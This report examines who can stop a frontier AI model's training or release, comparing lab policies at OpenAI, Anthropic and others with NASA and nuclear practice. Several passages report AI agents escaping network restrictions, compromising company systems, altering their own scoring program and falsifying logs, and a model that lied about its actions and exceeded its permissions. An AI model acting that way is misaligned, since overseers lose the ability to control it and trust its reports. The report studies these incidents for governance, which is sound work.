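# Who should be able to stop a frontier AI model: separating technical review from design authority

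## Three decisions about a frontier model: design, technical review and risk acceptance

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies make such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The people who design a model there usually also decide whether it is safe enough to train further or release. Expert reviewers test the model and report what they find, but mostly they only advise. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) states that at most laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the matter. Companies and legislators now face the practical question of whether expert reviewers should be able to stop a model.

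Suppose a company has finished a model and plans to launch it next Tuesday. Its safety policy requires that the model not give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company's evidence is a week of tests in which the model refused almost every dangerous request. A reviewer says this evidence falls short because the testers never removed the model's refusals to see what it could do without them. The reviewer thinks nobody has yet shown the model to be safe enough, but does not claim that it is dangerous. Closing this gap in the evidence would take three weeks. The launch team thinks the gap is small, and a competitor is about to release a rival model. Somebody has to decide whether to launch on Tuesday or wait.

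### Where someone could say no

The argument over Tuesday's launch comes late in the model's development. Developers make a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, they feed huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network, using many thousands of specialised chips, and adjust the network's numerical weights until it predicts the data well. In post-training, they adjust the same weights further, using chosen examples and trial and error on graded tasks, so that the model follows instructions, writes working code and refuses some requests. They test the model throughout this process, and their own staff start using it before the public does.

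A reviewer could step in before a large training run. Stopping is cheapest then because the company has not yet spent the money, but there is also the least evidence because there is no model to test. After training, reviewers can examine the model, but someone could also steal the file of weights. The next opportunity comes before internal deployment, meaning use within the company that made the model. Outsiders see little of this stage, yet a model that writes the company's code may have wide access to the company's computers. Public release follows, and if the company lets people download the weights, it cannot take them back. Finally, a model can get new permissions long after release. The same weights pose different risks in a chat window and in an agent that can run commands or spend money.

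Rosenbacke and colleagues would apply a power to stop to a shorter list of decisions: starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The list does not include internal deployment as such. It includes agents because of an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reviewer whose authority began at public release could not have intervened, because the agents were running internally.

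Reviews also need to be repeated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, bases the timing of each review on how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Training runs, post-training, releases and incidents would each trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would track the live system's behaviour. On this view, an approval given in March is weak evidence about a model that the company retrained in May.

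### What the argument about Tuesday is about

The launch team and the reviewer could easily talk past each other, because three decisions are in play.

Design authority is the power to decide what to build, how and on what schedule, and when to propose it as ready. In an AI company, executives and research leads hold this power. Technical review is the decision about whether the evidence meets the stated safety requirement. Engineers use the term risk acceptance for the decision about whether to go ahead with the risk that remains after the review.

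Technical review and risk acceptance can have different outcomes. The chief executive might agree with the reviewer's whole memo and launch anyway, reasoning that the model will help hospitals and that a three-week delay would also harm people. No test result can settle whether that is right. Or the reviewer might find the requirement met, and the chief executive might still hold the launch because the requirement now looks too lax. A biologist has a strong claim to be believed about whether a test measures help with weapons, but no special standing to say how much danger the public should bear for a better model. The chief executive has no special standing on that question either, and the people who would bear the danger have no part in the decision.

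The finding cannot be fully separated from the value judgement, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Whoever wrote the requirement had therefore already accepted some risk on everyone's behalf, and whoever can waive it can accept more. A waiver, which is formal permission to depart from a requirement in a particular case, leaves the reviewer's finding in place but lets the project go ahead anyway. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA listed 4,222 shuttle hazards that could destroy the craft and kill the crew, and had waivers in place for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

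One person or office can hold all three powers. A single programme controlled the shuttle's schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers. At a lower level, investigators found that one safety official in Houston held four overlapping roles and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The equivalent in an AI company is a chief executive who sets the launch date, signs off the safety policy and then approves the release. Even if that executive is honest and careful, nobody can tell afterwards whether they judged the evidence good enough or decided to launch despite finding it inadequate, because both decisions lead to the same launch.

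Rosenbacke and colleagues divide the subject differently, into the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Their division helps show who lacks which of these, but a reviewer could have authority to stop a launch on two different grounds. One is that the evidence is incomplete, in which case the company has to run more tests, perhaps for three weeks. The other is that the remaining risk seems too high even though the evidence is complete, and a reviewer who blocks a launch for that reason is deciding what the model's benefits are worth. It is much easier to justify giving experts the first kind of authority.

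### How much power a reviewer can have

"Advisory" and "binding" cover a range of arrangements. The table applies six of them to the Tuesday launch.

| Power | What the reviewer can do | Who can override it | What the override costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comment | Send a memo | The launch team | Nothing, unless the memo surfaces later |
| Publish | Make the finding public | The chief executive | Bad press; questions from customers and regulators |
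| Demand a written answer | Hold the launch until a named person replies | The chief executive, by signing a reply | Reasons on file that a court or inquiry can read |
| Delay | Hold the launch for a fixed period | An appeal body, if there is one; otherwise nobody until the period ends | The effort of an appeal |
| Veto | Stop the launch by objecting | Only a body that the contract or law names, such as a board or court | A formal override on the record; without one, a breach of contract or law |
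| Approve | Stop the launch by not signing | The same body as for a veto | The same, and the company must explain why it could not satisfy the reviewer |

The company can always go ahead eventually under the first three. A delay binds it temporarily, and the last two bind it until someone with the right to overrule them does so.

A veto and an approval rule differ when the reviewer has not made up their mind. Suppose launch day arrives and the extra tests are half finished. Under a veto, the model launches unless the reviewer can say what is wrong with it, while under an approval rule it waits. The choice therefore determines whether the reviewer must show a problem or the developer must show that the model is safe to launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA had put the burden of proof on the wrong side during Columbia's last flight. Managers turned down engineers' request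 for pictures of the damage, so the engineers had to prove a danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The year before, a task force had proposed an approval rule under which an independent safety office, NASA and its contractor would each have held one of "three keys" to certifying a flight.

The consequences of overriding a veto also depend on where the veto power comes from. If it rests on a contract, a company told to stop can withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work somewhere the contract does not reach, as Rosenbacke and colleagues concede about their own proposal. They also warn that a body may hold a power without using it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, and had used many of its powers but never the strongest one.

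### The parts of independence

A veto gives a reviewer little power if the launch team can quickly replace them. A reviewer's independence depends on who appoints them, who pays them, who can dismiss them, and what they are allowed to see. A reviewer may be independent in some of these respects but not in others.

Reviewers often lose their independence because of how they are funded. At NASA, the shuttle programme bought safety services from the space centres' safety offices, so its budget affected how much safety review it got, and the reviewers' livelihoods depended on the programme they reviewed. The accident board criticised this arrangement without finding anyone corrupt. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets stricter financial rules as the stakes rise. The lightest audits require only ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. More demanding audits add cooling-off periods and a limit on dependence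 on any one client, and at the top two of the four levels, the money must come from someone other than the company under audit. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that all participating laboratories pay into a pooled fund, and they want the power to stop a model to be held by someone the laboratory cannot dismiss.

Access gets less attention than money but matters about as much. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of audit, which differ mainly in access. At the first, a small team spends a few weeks with the model, largely through the kind of interface that customers use, and takes most of what the company says on trust, at an estimated price of $300,000 to $600,000. At the second, auditors work for months, repeat the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one the company deploys, for perhaps $1 million or more. At the third, they can look at any system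 or decision and talk to anyone relevant, year round, which would cost several million dollars a year. The fourth is meant to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors. The paper, from January 2026, called the third level very difficult at the time and the fourth infeasible. It describes all its prices as loose guesses.

In the Tuesday launch, the reviewer wants to know what the model can do with its refusals removed, which requires testing a version without safeguards. A reviewer with only the customer's interface cannot run that test, and can honestly report only that a few weeks of trying turned up nothing alarming. Even with a veto, that reviewer could act only on what the company chose to show. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors may. That works well when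 the company needs the reviewer's sign-off, but a company loses very little by refusing access to a reviewer who can only comment.

No arrangement makes a reviewer fully independent. The people able to judge a frontier model have often worked, or will later work, for a company that makes one, and they depend on the model's developer to explain what they are reviewing.

### Where the terms come from, and where they fit badly

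The technical term "design authority" comes from industries where machines outlast the people who designed them. A nuclear power station runs for decades and its owner modifies it, but the vendor may have kept much of the knowledge of why each part is as it is. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency, addressed this problem in *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003). The World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* cites that report for the name "Design Authority", meaning the unit inside an operating company responsible for the safety of the plant's design.

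*Design Authority Capability* (2025), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets out what inspectors should expect of a nuclear design authority. It should be independent of the people who run the plant and have access to the company's board. It can approve or reject a change to the design, but if it thinks the plant is running unsafely, it can only recommend a suspension. These powers make it much closer to a reviewer than its name suggests. Design authority over an AI model, in the ordinary sense, means deciding what to build and proposing it as ready, which is closer to the work a nuclear design authority checks.

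The idea of "technical authority" reached NASA from the US Navy's submarine programmes through the Columbia investigation, which recommended putting engineers with no responsibility for cost or schedule in charge of NASA's technical requirements and all waivers of them. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* say that the agency's version implements that recommendation. Its *Technical Authority Process* states the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work", but allows an engineering technical authority to also serve as a programme's systems engineering manager under certain conditions.

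Both terms depend on there being a design that someone can read. ONR expects a design authority to know in detail why the design is as it is, and to be able to reproduce the calculations behind it if needed. Nobody can do this for a frontier model. Its developers choose the network's structure, the data and the training procedure, but not most of the resulting abilities, which they learn about by testing the model after training. A reviewer who doubts a model can run more tests but cannot check it by calculation, as an engineer can recalculate the load on a pipe from its drawing. A test that finds nothing may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

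Unlike a pipe, a frontier model can also react to being inspected. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, during the 2026 incident at OpenAI, the agents under evaluation altered the program that was scoring them and falsified their activity logs.

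## What AI companies' own rules say about who decides

If OpenAI were planning Tuesday's launch, the reviewer's complaint that the testers never removed the model's refusals would be a strong one, because OpenAI's own rules call for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. The complaint would go to a panel of senior staff, who could recommend waiting three weeks, but the chief executive could still launch on Tuesday. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer would make the decision together.

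Most of these rules are promises that companies have made about their own conduct and can change. One firmer rule is OpenAI's commitment to two state attorneys general that a committee of its board can halt a release.

### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main policy on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI research that improves AI itself. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and the policy calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified those safeguards.

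For each model the policy covers, staff run automated tests and send a report of the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or tests by human experts, before deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether these reduce the risk enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. Under the policy, the group should try to keep its demands as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

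All of that is technical review. Appendix B of the policy gives risk acceptance to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, who also makes the final decision to launch. The appendix says the group has no ability to "filibuster", so reviewers cannot hold up a model by staying silent or delaying. Of the six powers a reviewer might have over the Tuesday launch, the group has the weakest, the power to comment. An override would leave a record, because OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning and lets employees ask for a summary of its recommendation.

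Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A chief executive who found the group obstructive could choose not to reappoint its members. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which sits below the group, and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

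OpenAI has a much stricter rule for some of its internal work, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which it published after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Automated monitors watch training and evaluation runs in which the more capable models use tools. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By contrast, the advisory group's doubts about a launch don't stop it unless the chief executive shares them.

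### The board committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, who directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the board may also reverse a decision by leadership or order a different course.

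OpenAI had set these rules itself, but they gained some legal backing in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but also a stated public mission. A nonprofit controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change in return for a list of commitments.

Four of the undertakings in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) bear on who can stop a model:

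- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not be a director of the corporation, though he may attend the corporation's board meetings and see its papers.
- On safety and security matters, the committee and the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and must leave shareholders' financial interests out of account.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the corporation gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's safety and security actions.
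- The committee can order safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it.

Delaware obtained the same power to halt releases, as Delaware News (2025) reported.

The last item on the list lets the committee stop a model that has passed every threshold. The committee can therefore decide that the remaining risk is too high, as well as find fault with the evidence. Its members are directors with a legal duty to a public mission, so its claim to make that judgement rests on more than expertise.

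It is less clear whether OpenAI must hold a model back until the committee decides. An approval rule would require this and a veto would not, but the memorandum contains language for both. The contract, which OpenAI had to give to the California attorney general, presumably has the answer. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" action, so outsiders do not know what the committee gets to approve.

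The undertakings are also harder to drop than a company policy. California and OpenAI can end the memorandum only by written agreement, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before making a material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not mention consent.

How well the committee can use its power depends on what it knows, and critics have a good case on this point. Its members are part-time directors who depend on safety assessments from people who work for the chief executive. The Not For Private Gain campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. It also observed that every director except Kolter sat on both boards, although OpenAI had promised a second director for the nonprofit alone within a year of the restructuring. Still, the committee's power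 is not just a formality, since Kolter said in testimony quoted by the campaign that the committee had formally requested two delays.

The committee gained some technical depth in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend), announced that he was joining it and the nonprofit's board. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that his arrival was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

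### The version written for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. At the time, OpenAI (2026) called the older *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to Appendix B of the older document for details of who approves a deployment.

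In the older policy, OpenAI commits to working with third-party evaluators if it decides a model warrants deeper testing and good evaluators are available. In the newer one, it "may solicit" outside input. The newer policy also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases. Not For Private Gain argues that these differences matter because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer, weaker policy. The commitments found only in the older one, including the halt at the Critical threshold, then depend on OpenAI choosing to keep them.

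The committee's role in changing the rules has also become less definite. In 2024 OpenAI said that the committee would approve a planned framework for model launches. Under Appendix B, the advisory group recommends changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and leadership decides, as usual. Material changes to the 2026 document go to the committee "for oversight". The approval right in the contract might cover such changes, but that can't be confirmed without reading the contract.

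The older policy is due for an update, which OpenAI said in August 2026 would cover safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has a similar structure, with separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

### Anthropic: two signatures

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, centres on a Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. In it, Anthropic has to explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

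Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write a draft assessment. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and this feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The same two people decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company can accept the risk and go ahead with its plans for development and deployment.

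The officer may have more power than anyone on OpenAI's advisory group. Anthropic's policy requires "final review and approval" from both the officer and the chief executive, and lists approving development and deployment decisions among the officer's duties. On a plain reading, an officer who refused to sign would hold up the model. But Anthropic has not written down what happens if the two disagree, and the officer works for the company the chief executive runs.

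After making their decision, the chief executive and the officer must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the full report and the internal feedback. The Trust exists to give some control of Anthropic to people without a direct stake in its profits. It elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, as *Fortune* reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). Directors who thought the decision reckless could presumably intervene, but the policy does not require the company to wait for them.

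### When the board and the Trust must approve

The only exception is for decisions in which marginal risk plays a major role. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to a world that already contains other companies' models, whereas absolute risk is all the danger the model poses after safeguards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four companies sell models that could help someone carry out a biological attack, and that the chance of such an attack is 5 per cent a year. If one company withdrew its model, most would-be attackers would switch to another, and the chance might fall only to 4.8 per cent. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own model adds just 0.2 percentage points. Yet if all four withdrew, nearly the whole 5 per cent might disappear. Each company's argument is sound on its own, but accepting all four means accepting a total risk that none of the companies would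 defend.

When Anthropic relies heavily on such an argument, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The company must also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits continuing would bring, and what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation. A second approval makes sense here, because deciding whether the 0.2 points excuse going ahead means judging how much to blame a company for a danger it shares with others.

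The clause applies only if marginal risk played a "major" role, and the policy gives judgement calls on interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is a weakness, because the officer has a large say in when the clause applies and is also one of the two people whose power it limits. The board and the Trust will see the report and could object to the officer's reading, but only after the approval.

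Approving a Risk Report is also different from approving a launch. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. For a riskier internal model, it has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish this analysis. A later Risk Report reviews whether the decision to use the model internally was reasonable. Outsiders may therefore learn of an internal deployment weeks after it began.

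### Anthropic's outside reviewers

External review is compulsory only when the Risk Report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the published version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the company's conclusions. The Trust can ask for a review at other times, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. It gained both powers in April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history.

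To count as independent, a reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must have no close personal ties to anyone there. The reviewers see nearly everything in the report, though Anthropic can divide the sections among several of them. They comment publicly on the reasoning, any conclusions they dispute and the redactions. They can publish anything that isn't confidential.

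The reviewers cannot block anything, and their reviews may well come late. Anthropic ordinarily sends the report to the board and the Trust after the two executives have approved it, and to the reviewers within a week of that. The reviewers then have 30 days, so in the Tuesday example a damning review could appear a month after the launch. Anthropic says that it would like reviewers to finish before the board and the Trust look at the report, and that it may require this later.

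### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers follow the same broad pattern in less detail. Google DeepMind (2025) described risk assessments that end with an explicit judgment on whether a risk is acceptable, and in April 2026 it added a new class of capability levels to track. Under the 2025 text of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that has reached a critical level can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. General release of such a model therefore requires approval, but the company appoints the people who give it.

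Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 gives the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. Staff send them test results and a recommendation, which must argue, among other things, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, a leadership team reads the reviewers' assessment and either asks for more work or approves the release. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 assigns particular risks to staff members it calls "risk owners".

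### Assessors inside the companies

Since October 2026, two companies have let outside evaluators work almost as members of staff. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as an employee. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

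In November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These assessors answer the objection that outside reviewers see only what a customer sees. They could find out, perhaps before Tuesday, whether the testers had removed the refusals. But neither arrangement gives them a veto. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for an agency that can give the bank orders. An embedded assessor who thinks a launch is a mistake can argue against it inside the company and later publish the disagreement.

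The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside auditing to more companies. It is a set of voluntary commitments that developers signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor hired under it could stop a model only if the company agreed to give the auditor that power.

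The table sets out the arrangements at all six developers.

| Company | Reviewer | Decider | Override | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, appointed by leadership | Chief executive or a designee | The board can reverse a decision; its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Four embedded assessors without a veto; undertakings to two attorneys general; Accord auditor |
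| Anthropic | Internal experts who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise they hear afterwards | External reviewers who can comment publicly; METR staff without a veto; Accord auditor |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | Internal governance body | Ordinary company management and board | Accord auditor |
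| Microsoft | Staff who test the model and make a recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | Ordinary company management and board | Not among the Accord's six companies |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Leadership team | Ordinary company management and board | Accord auditor |
| xAI | Staff "risk owners" | Company management | Ordinary company management and board | Accord auditor, through SpaceX |

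### Why executives keep the decision

The companies argue more for flexibility than for letting executives decide. Anthropic's main reason is competition. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026. It now argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the best models.

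It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe, it promises to match their precautions or delay.

OpenAI similarly allows itself to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival.

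Both companies also say the field moves too fast for fixed rules. Anthropic found that listing the exact controls for future models was too rigid, and OpenAI points out that it now releases models more often. Anthropic adds that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the outside review it wants, and it calls its own programme an experiment.

These are decent reasons for not binding a company to stop regardless of what its competitors do, but much weaker reasons for letting executives overrule a technical finding. A rival's releases don't affect whether the testers removed the model's refusals. A company worried about competition could let its reviewers make the final decision on whether the evidence is complete, and still allow its chief executive to launch, openly and with stated reasons. The chief executive would lose only the ability to describe weak evidence as adequate.

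Anthropic writes that third parties should ultimately govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. So it accepts binding outside review in principle, provided its competitors are subject to it too.

Critics reply that flexible rules fail when they are needed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, said that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the rewrite, defends the change on the grounds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Both points can be true. If the company could always withdraw the promise to pause, then people who treated it as binding were mistaken,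 and Anthropic's critics are right to want something firmer.

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside checks, including one in April that gave the Trust new powers.

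Not For Private Gain makes the opposite complaint about OpenAI, whose *Preparedness Framework* had not changed since April 2025. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to receive that rating, and the campaign found that the framework still did not specify the safeguards such a model requires. The campaign wants OpenAI to publish the contract that defines the committee's approval right and to disclose when and how the committee has used its powers.

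## How training and release decisions have been made in practice

Companies rarely publish cases in which their own reviewers objected to a model. If a reviewer's objection delays a launch by three weeks, outsiders may never hear why. If an executive overrules the reviewer, the dispute is more likely to become public later, through a lawsuit, a resignation or a leak. We therefore can't use the known cases to estimate how often reviewers get their way, but they show some of the ways companies can overrule or bypass reviewers, and who has managed to stop a model.

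### OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review new models before release. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey and is based on what insiders said.

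On 23 November 2022, apparently during the same test, somebody complained on Microsoft's support site that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Windows Central, in *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, connected the post to an Indian trial of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. The complaint closely resembled the ones that followed Bing Chat's launch the next February, so a committee following the trial could have learned something from it.

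Hagey also reports that in the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The committee may have rejected the other two, or it may not have finished reviewing them. If the rule was that enhancements needed approval, those two had to wait either way.

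A year later, the dispute was over whether the joint board had to review a model at all. Screenshots said to come from the Slack account of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, reportedly show Altman telling her that the company's lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need the board's review. OpenAI's lead counsel contradicted this, according to Windows Central's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

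In a deposition played in court in May 2026, Murati described what appears to be the same episode. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her testimony is better evidence than the anonymous accounts because she gave it under oath, but she now runs a rival AI company and was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns another.

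The GPT-4 Turbo dispute was about whether the model fell within the committee's remit, and nobody claimed the right to overrule the committee. According to Murati's evidence, the chief executive tried to settle the question of remit by citing legal advice that the lawyers had not given. The same kind of dispute could arise over the Safety and Security Committee's approval right, because its scope is undisclosed.

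The directors could in principle have dealt with all this by dismissing the chief executive, but they depended on him for information. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board was extremely concerned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

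In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that about 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation. He was back within days. Murati, despite her complaints, wanted him to stay because she feared that the company would fall apart. Dismissal is the strongest formal power a board has over a chief executive, and it failed here because the employees would not accept it. A reviewer's veto over one launch is a smaller decision for staff to accept, but it would also depend on their obeying it.

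### Nine days to test GPT-4o

If reviewers have too little time to find problems, executives can release a model without bypassing or overruling them. OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launching it in May 2024, according to unnamed people cited by Fortune (2024). In the Tuesday example, the missing tests alone would take three weeks.

OpenAI had a review body by then, the Safety Advisory Group. A letter to Altman from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cites the company's statement from that month that the group was already reviewing models before deployment. The group may have been satisfied with nine days' work, but if it wasn't, it could only recommend more time. A fixed right to delay would have been more useful here than a veto, because the testers had not had time to find grounds for an objection.

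### Models that companies held back in 2026

By 2026 companies were openly delaying and restricting models. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had "critical" abilities in cyberattack. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI slowed down because critical abilities had not been ruled out, even though nobody had shown that Astra had them. An approval rule would work the same way.

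The delay was short. On 3 September, 27 days after that announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI planned to restrict the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for longer, offering them first to a group of testers and later more widely for defensive work. It also said it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and had added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity.

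Anthropic likewise restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview that year. Restricting access lets a company act on a reviewer's doubts without cancelling the launch, and a reviewer with a veto would presumably spend much of their time negotiating such restrictions.

At the end of September, OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The company planned to keep the underlying model and train it again with rewards for the right behaviour, according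 to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

This is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished model because of what its safety tests found, and OpenAI deserves credit for saying so publicly. It is weaker evidence about who holds power there. The company attributed the decision to itself and let its head of safety systems explain it, which leaves open whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against the launch or executives had already decided. Safety also conflicted little with sales in this case, because customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then lies about it, and OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the day after announcing the cancellation. A model that reviewers opposed despite customer demand would be a better test of their influence.

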